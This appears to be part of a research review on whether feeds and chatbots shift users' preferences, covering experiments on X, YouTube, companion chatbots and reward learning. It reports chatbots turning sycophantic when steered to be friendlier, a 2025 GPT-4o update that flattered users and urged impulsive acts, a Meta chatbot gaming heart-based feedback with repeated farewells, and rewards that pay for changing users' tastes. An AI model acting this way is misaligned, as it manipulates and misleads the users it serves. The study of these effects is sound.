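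The data on followed accounts support this. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was also 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher for those who had switched. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on which accounts people followed.

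However, these samples are small. Only 556 of the people who had started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the difference between 8.0 and 11.7 percent is about ten people.

Newly followed accounts are among the changes described earlier that can be mistaken for a change in preferences. A user may always have liked this kind of commentary and only now have discovered who produces it, in which case the lasting change is to their list of subscriptions. The sleep reminders studied by Luo and colleagues may have worked in a similar way, by changing the algorithm's estimate of the user.

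The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi takes a similar view in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He attributes the effects to amplifying engaging posts, after which users change whom they follow, rather than to direct ideological persuasion.

Still, the users did change, because they answered questions about Trump and Ukraine differently. Most of these answers reflect beliefs or judgments about events rather than preferences. The ranking of policy areas is closest to a preference as defined here, since people had to put one thing above another. But it concerns what the government should do, and a person can come to care more about crime without wanting to see more posts about it.

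Participants in the experiment also answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so their answers may partly reflect what they had read that week. The evidence that opinions last comes from a different group, the long-term users whose views stayed the same when they switched the algorithm off.

### Why switching an algorithm off can miss its effects

The best-known earlier experiment tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while the control group kept the algorithmic feed.

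The chronological feed reduced daily use by about a fifth compared with the algorithmic feed. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, people with the algorithmic feed spent 73 percent more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more.

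*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook also cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Yet it had no detectable effect on political polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation. In a related experiment, researchers cut people's exposure to politically like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third for three months and found no effect on any of eight attitude measures.

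It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the algorithms had never influenced anyone. Suppose a viewer starts with a chronological feed in which 5 percent of the clips show fights. They move to an algorithmic feed, follow ten fight channels they find there, and later switch back. With invented numbers, their feed might look like this:

| Stage | Fight channels followed | Share of clips showing fights |
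|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, before | 0 | 5% |
| Algorithmic feed | 10 | 30% |
| Chronological feed, afterward | 10 | 25% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share by 25 points, but switching it off lowered it by only 5. An experiment that began by switching it off would find a small effect on the share and could easily find none on the viewer's opinions. The same would happen even if the viewer followed no channels, as long as the first months of exposure had changed the viewer and the change faded slowly.

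Experiments that take people off a platform also remove the posts of accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point out that one such experiment in 2018 found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization. A 2020 version found that leaving lowered support for Trump, but the result did not meet the statistical standard the researchers had set in advance.

The null results on Facebook and Instagram have other possible explanations besides lasting effects of early exposure. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds still saw posts shared by friends who had algorithmic feeds. People's opinions may also be hard to change in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. Platforms also differ in how much political content people see, and on Facebook it is only a small part.

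The asymmetry on X could also have come from differences between the two groups of users. People who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and they had rejected the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter.

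Another reason not to treat the "on" experiment as a test of first exposure is that Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, so many people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the algorithmic one before. If early exposure had permanent effects, these users should already have had some of them. The experiment is more safely read as a test of returning to the algorithm after a period without it.

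### A feed of random posts in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) avoids the problem of followed accounts because its experiment ran on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, where people rarely follow one another. From February to December 2023, the platform replaced the personalized feeds of about two million randomly chosen users with randomly drawn posts. Kalra analyzed about 232,000 active users who read Hindi, including a control group.

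The analysis focused on posts that a Google program classified as toxic, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority. In the first month, people with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts and spent 35 percent less time on the app. They also shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts, but were 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra concludes that users have largely fixed tastes and seek out content the algorithm no longer shows them.

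Satiation could produce the same pattern. People who see fewer toxic posts may tire of them less and so share a larger fraction of those they see. Either way, people didn't quickly lose their taste for toxic posts when they saw fewer of them.

The random feed instead increased exposure for users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts. They saw about 13 a month rather than 10, but didn't share more of them. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing the effect of adding exposure, but three extra posts a month is a very small increase.

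Kalra also surveyed users after the random feeds had ended and found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups. The survey was precise enough to rule out differences of more than about 5 percentage points. Users followed hardly any accounts that could have kept showing them the old content, so this is stronger evidence than the Facebook experiment that users' opinions don't depend on continued exposure to a personalized feed. The experiment doesn't show how those opinions and tastes formed, because everyone in the analysis had been using the personalized feed before it began.

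### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

Viewing figures alone can't settle the earlier dispute over whether YouTube's recommendations draw people toward extreme videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to try to separate the effect of recommendations from that of people's own tastes.

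The experiment started with the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom had watched some far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One took the top recommendation beside each video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage.

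On average, the bots that followed the algorithm's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person did. If the algorithm pulled people toward extremes, the bots should have ended up with more partisan ones. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. After 30 to 40 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the recommendations beside each video, whether the bot had watched 30 far-right videos or 120 before the switch. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. A viewer whose interests change can therefore change their recommendations fairly quickly, provided they choose different videos.

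The experiment tested what YouTube supplies, the third step from habituation to drift. It can't test whether recommendations change people, because bots have no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as the gap between what the person watched and what the bot that followed recommendations watched. If recommendations in 2019 gave someone a taste for far-right videos, they would count that taste in 2022 as the person's own. The person's later viewing may also have followed recommendations shown that day.

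The results are also limited because the histories came only from desktop computers and the bots squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days. They apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, which the company said had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent.

Other audits give mixed results on what platforms recommend. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes an "amplification paradox", in which audits find that recommender systems promote extreme content but real users rarely watch it unless it already suits their tastes. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), which simulated viewers, the recommendations drifted away from political topics toward cheerful entertainment. If that is typical, a system that maximizes immediate attention may often do so by recommending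 lighter content.

### Slanted and escalating recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested people instead of bots, in four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a copy of YouTube built by the researchers. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. For some people, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

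The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 points more often. But people picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points because the mix of videos offered had changed, so the shift is not evidence that tastes changed.

Attitudes barely changed. The researchers could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 toward more conservative views, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments.

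The fourth experiment comes closest to testing escalation directly. In the actual recommendations they had collected, Liu and colleagues found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones, so they built their own escalating sequences about the minimum wage. About 1,000 people watched either a sequence that became more extreme or one that stayed at the same level, without choosing any of the videos. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. Liberal or conservative videos did have a modest effect on moderates, so the experiment could detect some persuasion.

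This counts against the idea that an escalating sequence is especially persuasive over one sitting, but it provides little evidence about habituation. The earlier experiments in the series lasted 23 minutes on average, and videos about the minimum wage don't usually provoke a strong emotional reaction, so there may have been little response to wear off. Liu and colleagues also measured opinions about the policy, whereas a test of escalation would measure whether people now wanted to watch something more extreme.

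People may click on more extreme content even though their preferences haven't changed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which ranking news by engagement raised clicks on extreme items by about 20 percent. People with extreme views reacted to articles more actively, which pushed the articles they liked up the list. Other people tend to click on whatever is near the top, so moving the same articles back down might undo the whole effect.

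### Ratings, music and films

There is less research on taste itself. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues report three laboratory experiments on whether a system's predictions influence people's own ratings. In two of them, people rated television programs right after watching them. The researchers were looking for anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it.

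Later experiments used jokes, and in some of them the researchers told participants that the system expected them to love or hate a joke. According to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, predictions shown as a precise number biased people's ratings considerably more than predictions shown as stars or a thumbs-up. The format shouldn't have mattered so much if the predictions had changed how funny people found the jokes. Much of the effect is probably in how people report their enjoyment, since a precise number is easier to copy onto a rating scale. That is still a problem for a system that learns from ratings, because it may be learning from its own predictions.

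Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to testing a lasting change in taste. They recruited 110 people in southern Europe who didn't know much electronic music. After four weeks without intervention, the participants listened to a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks. Half heard a wide variety of styles and half a narrower selection. They completed the final questionnaire after four more weeks without recommendations.

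The share of people who were fairly open to listening to electronic music rose from 73 to 86 percent in the varied group and from 76 to 82 percent in the other. Porcaro and colleagues see this as a sign of long-term influence, but the number of open listeners changed little. It went from 33 of 45 people to 36 of 42 in the varied group, and from 37 of 49 to 36 of 44 in the other. The second group's percentage rose despite the lower count because fewer people answered the final questionnaire.

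The study also had no comparison group that received no music, so people may have become more open for other reasons or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The whole treatment was one hour of listening. The four-week gap is a strength that most of the political experiments lack, but the study shows at most that people became more willing to try something unfamiliar, not that they wanted anything stronger.

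Tastes seem to respond to surroundings over longer periods. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) compared people who had moved with similar people who had stayed. The movers' musical tastes shifted somewhat toward those of their new surroundings. Friends, concerts and local radio could all have contributed, and the study did not randomly assign people to move, so we can't infer from it what a recommender system can do.

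No published human experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a feed makes people prefer more intense content. The nearest result from those years is a simulation. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate 50 film viewers and showed them only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated viewers tended to rate those genres higher. This shows that the program can imitate the mere-exposure effect, as its developers intended, but it is not evidence about people.

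### What longer and more direct tests would need

The political experiments lasted from less than half an hour to about ten months, and most were at the short end. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experiments, suggests that short experiments can underestimate long-term effects. When YouTube made its homepage recommendations more varied, the number of people watching at least one video a day rose, and the effect was still growing after four months. In the Pandora advertising experiment described earlier, effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. These are effects on use rather than taste, but tastes could well change at least as slowly.

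A platform may have changed by the time a long experiment ends. The results from X apply to its algorithm in the summer of 2023, and those from Facebook and Instagram apply to their algorithms in 2020. X's owner can also change what the algorithm promotes, so the direction of the political effect could reverse even if people respond to their feeds the same way.

Researchers' limited access to platforms is another obstacle. Gauthier and colleagues could work independently only because X offered its users a choice of feeds. Working independently also left them with a smaller sample, and they had to rely on participants' own reports of which feed they had used. The Facebook and Instagram researchers had much better data, but Meta helped shape the questions and methods. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate that collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said the company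 had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

Researchers could run a first test of escalation without a platform's help, though. Liu and colleagues could have ended their fourth experiment by asking every participant to choose between the same two videos, one mild and one extreme. With about 500 people in each group, that single choice would have been enough to reliably detect a rise from 25 to 33 percent in the share choosing the extreme video.

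## Do chatbots change what their users want from them?

None of the feed experiments varied the intensity of what people saw for weeks and then measured what they wanted next. A chatbot trial came close, but it varied friendliness rather than violence. Over a month, people lost some enthusiasm for the friendlier chatbots, but using them increased people's interest in AI companionship. The trial gives no evidence that people came to prefer more friendliness.

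### Turning friendliness up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials with 3,532 British adults. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the main trial, 2,026 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

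The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot makes jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and talks as if it were invested in the user. Everyone used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces each word. The researchers trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then added it at one of the middle layers:

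adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes friendly replies more likely, a negative λ makes formal and distant ones more likely, and λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Each participant's chatbot stayed at one of five settings for the whole trial: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

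Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly lowered the relationship-seeking scores of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale. The same request changed the scores of strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

However, the steering vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users whether or not they were right. Sycophancy scores rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to the model's agreement with them.

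### Less enjoyment, more interest

The table compares the warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) with the cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1) in the month-long trial. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +11 after the first session, +4 after the twentieth | Warm fell 0.17 a session, cold rose 0.19 |
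| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change in the difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 a week overall, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 a week overall, faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for earlier answers |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank by 62 percent. Slightly more than half of that came from rising ratings for the cold versions, and the rest from falling ratings for the warm ones, which dropped only about 3 points in total. That decline fits habituation, and the steady difference in helpfulness suggests that people weren't simply getting bored with the study and marking everything down.

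The sadness measure, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. Losing a paid daily routine may have contributed, but that wouldn't explain why people with warm versions of the chatbot felt sadder than people with cold ones.

Intention to seek companionship is the closest measure of whether people's wants changed. People said how likely they were to use AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. A month with a warm version may have changed what they wanted, or taught them that AI could provide something they already wanted. The single-session trial is some evidence against the second explanation. One conversation should be enough to show people that a chatbot can be friendly, yet a month later, those who had talked to a warm version were no more interested in AI companionship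 than those who had talked to a cold one. However, they may have forgotten what they learned.

Beliefs seem to change with less exposure. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

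### Saying goodbye

To measure attachment through behavior, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers were about to shut down. Participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44 percent said goodbye, compared with 28 percent after a single session. Those who did so after the month also reported much more separation distress, at 66 points compared with 36.

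This is weaker evidence of wanting than it may seem. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month or the single session, and people may simply be more polite to a chatbot they have talked to 20 times. Within the month-long trial, goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm version, but their rate didn't differ clearly between the warm and cold versions overall. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps because they were curious how it would respond. Of those, 16 percent felt more negative about it afterward, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

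Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose liking and wanting, as defined earlier, had diverged. They used separation distress as a proxy for wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was as a proxy for liking.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| **Wanting fell or did not develop** | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.4 percent as showing signals of dependency formation. However, if both ratings had changed at random, about a quarter of people would have been in this group anyway. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person in 20 fell into this group with a warm version than with a cold one. The difference was about one in 12 between warm versions used for emotional conversations and cold versions used for political ones.

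The summary of a 2025 talk by Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. That fits the averages for the warm versions, but the most common pattern among individuals was for liking and wanting to rise together. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concludes that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence doesn't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

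### Did people come to prefer a warmer chatbot?

If preferences escalate, people who get used to a friendly chatbot should start to prefer an even friendlier one. Averaged over the month, appeal peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Separation distress and the intention to seek companionship also peaked at λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with drugs and gambling, where a larger dose usually makes dependence worse.

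They don't report where the peak was in each session, but the other results suggest that it moved down. A simplified curve shows why. Suppose a chatbot's appeal is

appeal = a + bλ − cλ²

where b is the pull of friendliness and c is how quickly too much of it puts people off. Appeal peaks at λ = b/(2c). With the five settings in the trial, the warm versions' average lead over the cold ones is 1.5b, because the other terms cancel out. If c stays the same, the peak therefore falls in proportion to the lead. A 62 percent drop in the lead would move a peak at 0.7 in the first session to about 0.27 in the twentieth. These values are only illustrative, since the researchers' own curves had a more complicated shape, but the direction is the opposite of what escalation predicts.

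In the toy model of video intensity, by contrast, the viewer's preferred level rises as they get used to what they see. Friendliness may work differently because people find an overly friendly machine strange, however long they have known it. Violence and friendliness could also differ in other ways, so a falling peak in preferred friendliness is weak evidence about violent video.

Participants in the trial also did not choose between intensities after the month. Each person rated only the version they had been given, so someone whose rating fell might still have wanted a warmer one. In the preliminary study, participants talked to four versions at once and ranked them by preference. Repeating that exercise after four weeks would have shown whether people who had become used to a warm version now ranked the warmest one higher.

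Chatbots have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.27. This trend could have happened without any change in what users want. If appeal peaks around λ = 0.5, companies that adjust their models to please people would make them warmer up to about that point and then stop.

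### Does flattery make people want to come back?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on how people judge a chatbot that affirms their views. Participants rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality than those of a less flattering chatbot. The researchers also expected a single flattering conversation to increase people's trust and their intention to return, and they concluded that users clearly prefer unconditional validation. An intention to return just after a pleasant conversation shows that people liked it, but not whether they now want more flattery than before.

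A longer trial comes closer to answering this question. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

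Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They were still more inclined to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

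The smaller gap need not mean that anyone's preferences changed. The weekly question was about the participant's own chatbot, so two people with identical tastes would answer differently if one had a chatbot they liked better. The difference also appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like an immediate reaction to the product than gradual drift. The drop in social satisfaction is harder to explain this way, because it concerns other people. The researchers suggest that getting understanding easily from a chatbot leads people to expect more of their friends. That would be escalation, but the drop was small and the measure was exploratory.

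The results also suggest that people don't always get used to a chatbot's warmth. In this trial, participants felt more understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks went by, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants felt less understood over time. The trials used different language models and asked different questions, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

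Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people talk briefly with each of the three chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they weren't more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is good evidence of a preference for flattery, but people had used the chatbots only briefly, so they either already had this preference or formed it within minutes.

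### Dependence, loneliness and well-being

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week randomized trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, the researchers registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100.

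*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that the type of voice and conversation influenced dependence and problematic use, and that people who already trusted the chatbot or felt socially drawn to it became more dependent. The trial can therefore show that a chatbot's design affects how much people rely on it, but it didn't test whether they came to want a more engaging voice or more personal conversations than before. Most studies of AI companions have the same gap. For example, the questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has an item on whether people feel an urge to use their companion "more and more", which would detect a growing desire for time with the companion but not for a more intense companion.

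In Kirk and colleagues' trial, too, existing differences between people were large. Heavy AI users scored 20 points higher on wanting future companionship than people who rarely or never used AI, over three times the effect of using a warm version of the chatbot for a month. Their earlier use may have created some of that demand, or people who like AI may use it more. Heckman's urns illustrate this problem. Lonelier people found the chatbots less engaging but wanted more AI companionship in future.

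If people wanted more because the chatbots were doing them good, their well-being should have improved. Warm versions lifted people's mood more than cold ones right after a conversation, by 2.9 points out of 100, but the advantage faded over the month. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the estimates make an effect larger than about 0.13 standard deviations unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the emotional conversations may have failed to improve their health rather than harmed it.

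SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a smaller experiment, led by Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia, that also found no benefit. Nearly 300 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a stranger from their year, talking to a very supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely than the journal writers. The experiment measured loneliness, so it doesn't show whether students wanted to keep using the chatbot.

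### Paid conversations and chosen ones

Kirk and colleagues measured future intentions on the last day of the trial. Without a later test of the same people, we can't tell whether the extra interest in companionship lasted or whether anyone acted on it. The trial also involved only five to ten minutes of use a day for four weeks, while some people use AI companions for months or years, and heavy users spend more time than that each day.

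All participants in both of Kirk and colleagues' trials talked to versions of one model, which was much smaller than the leading models of the time. A more capable chatbot might stay interesting for longer, or seem less strange when it is very warm. Companies typically train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this is when warmth appeals most. This is one of the problems for reward design discussed later.

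The trial also assigned people a chatbot and paid them to keep talking to it. Outside a trial, people can avoid companion chatbots or talk to them for hours, depending on how much they enjoy them. People came to like the cold versions more over 20 sessions, but this may be partly because they were assigned to use them. Someone who found the first conversation dull and wasn't being paid might never have had a second.

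## What moving preferences do to rewards learned from behavior

Companies that train chatbots on people's reactions and companies that rank videos by clicks both want their systems to do what people want. They use behavior to estimate how much people value each possible output, then train the system to maximize that estimate, which serves as its reward function. Most methods of estimating a reward function assume that people's preferences stay fixed while the company collects data and while the system is in use.

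### From choices to a reward function

The most direct method is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from what people do to the rewards that would explain it. A common version assumes that people usually pick the option they value more, but sometimes slip. If r is the value of a video to a viewer, then

P(picks fight over chase) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_fight − r_chase))

A viewer who picks the fight 25 percent of the time must therefore value it about 1.1 units less than the chase, because ln(0.25/0.75) ≈ −1.1. Using the formula requires assuming how often people choose the option they value less. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that behavior alone can't reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it.

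Engagement prediction estimates how users will react to content, without estimating how much they value it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) based its predictions on 50 million partial conversations, labeled with details such as how many more messages the user sent. The chatbot drafted several replies each time and sent the user the one with the highest predicted score.

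In the third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two chatbot responses, and developers fit a reward model to these ratings, often with the same formula as above. They then train the chatbot to score well on this model without straying too far from its earlier behavior.

Each method assumes in a different way that preferences are fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning typically pools choices made at different times, as if one person with fixed preferences had made them all. Engagement prediction assumes that users will react next month as they did last month. Training on ratings assumes that a judgment made just after reading a response will still hold later, and that it will hold for users other than the raters.

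Suppose a viewer picks street fights over car chases 25 percent of the time from January to June and 75 percent from July to December. Pooled over the year, that is 50 percent, so the formula values both equally, even though the viewer was not indifferent between them in either half of the year.

Giving recent choices more weight would fix this if the system had merely discovered a taste the viewer already had. The early choices would be poor evidence, perhaps because the viewer hadn't yet found good fight channels, and the error would shrink as data came in. If the viewer's tastes drifted, recent choices correctly describe their tastes in December, but the system may have helped create the preferences it now serves. If the viewer watches fights out of a craving but would choose chases when planning tomorrow's viewing, more data only make a wrong estimate more precise. Usage data don't distinguish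 these cases, so they can't show whether recent choices are reliable evidence.

### Whose preferences should count

Even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences at every moment would leave a decision to make. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which version of a person should judge what the system does. The differences show up in a small example with invented numbers, built like the earlier one about Bob. Each evening, a system shows a viewer either a car chase or a street fight. After a fight, the viewer has "December tastes" the next day. After a chase, they have "January tastes". They start with January tastes and value each video as follows:

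| Viewer's tastes | Chase | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | −4 |
| December | 2 | 8 |

If the *current* self judges each evening, the outcome is the same as with Bob. Ten evenings of fights are worth −4 + 9 × 8 = 68, compared with 60 for chases, and influencing the viewer gives a higher total over any period longer than six evenings.

If the *later* self judges everything in retrospect, the case for fights is stronger. A viewer who ends up with December tastes scores all ten evenings at 8, including the first one, which they disliked at the time. The total is 80, compared with 60 for chases. Changing the viewer's tastes then scores higher even over a single evening, because the viewer will judge the fight by the tastes it gave them.

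If the *initial* self judges, fights score −40 and chases 60, so the viewer gets chases. How safe this is depends on when the company learns the reward function. If it does so in December, when the viewer already prefers fights, ten evenings of fights score 80 and ten of chases 20. If the viewer then takes a break and comes back with January tastes, the system will still show them fights, which soon restores their December tastes. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning the reward function later may not help, because the viewer would again report preferring fights.

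An assistant that serves only a person's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He ends up hating the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

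The table shows what each of the eight objectives would do in the viewer's case, assuming that without the system the viewer would watch chases and keep their January tastes.

| Objective | Who judges | What the viewer gets | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self, evening by evening | Fights | Rewards changing people when that pays |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Fights | Ignores every earlier objection |
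| Initial reward | The self at the start | Chases | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The self who would have existed without the system | Chases | Can't count improvements the system makes possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, but the system may not alter how tastes develop | Chases | May leave the system little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for the next step only | Chases | Misses long-term harm and can still influence people |
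| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version has a veto | Chases | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires every version of the person to rate the system at least as highly as having no system. It then picks a policy that can't be improved for one version without hurting another. The January self would veto any fight, since each one scores 10 points less than a chase. A chase with better stunts would pass if both selves liked it more. But the rule permits nothing when the selves disagree about everything.

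Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective they examine either allows influence people may not want or blocks too much. Their examples prove that these failures are possible but don't show that they are common. The failures occur even though the formal system has full information about how people's preferences work, which no real system has, so better data alone would not solve the problem.

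### What training on approval has done

Carroll and colleagues compare training on human ratings to serving the later self, because people rate a response after it may already have flattered or persuaded them. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

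According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. Because several changes came at once, it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

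An experiment at Meta isolates the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give a message a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
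|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28 percent increase was from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Users often gave one as a conversation ended, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly mid-conversation. This behavior reflects a misreading of the hearts, since a heart on a farewell doesn't mean the user wants more farewells. The experiment didn't test whether users' own tastes changed.

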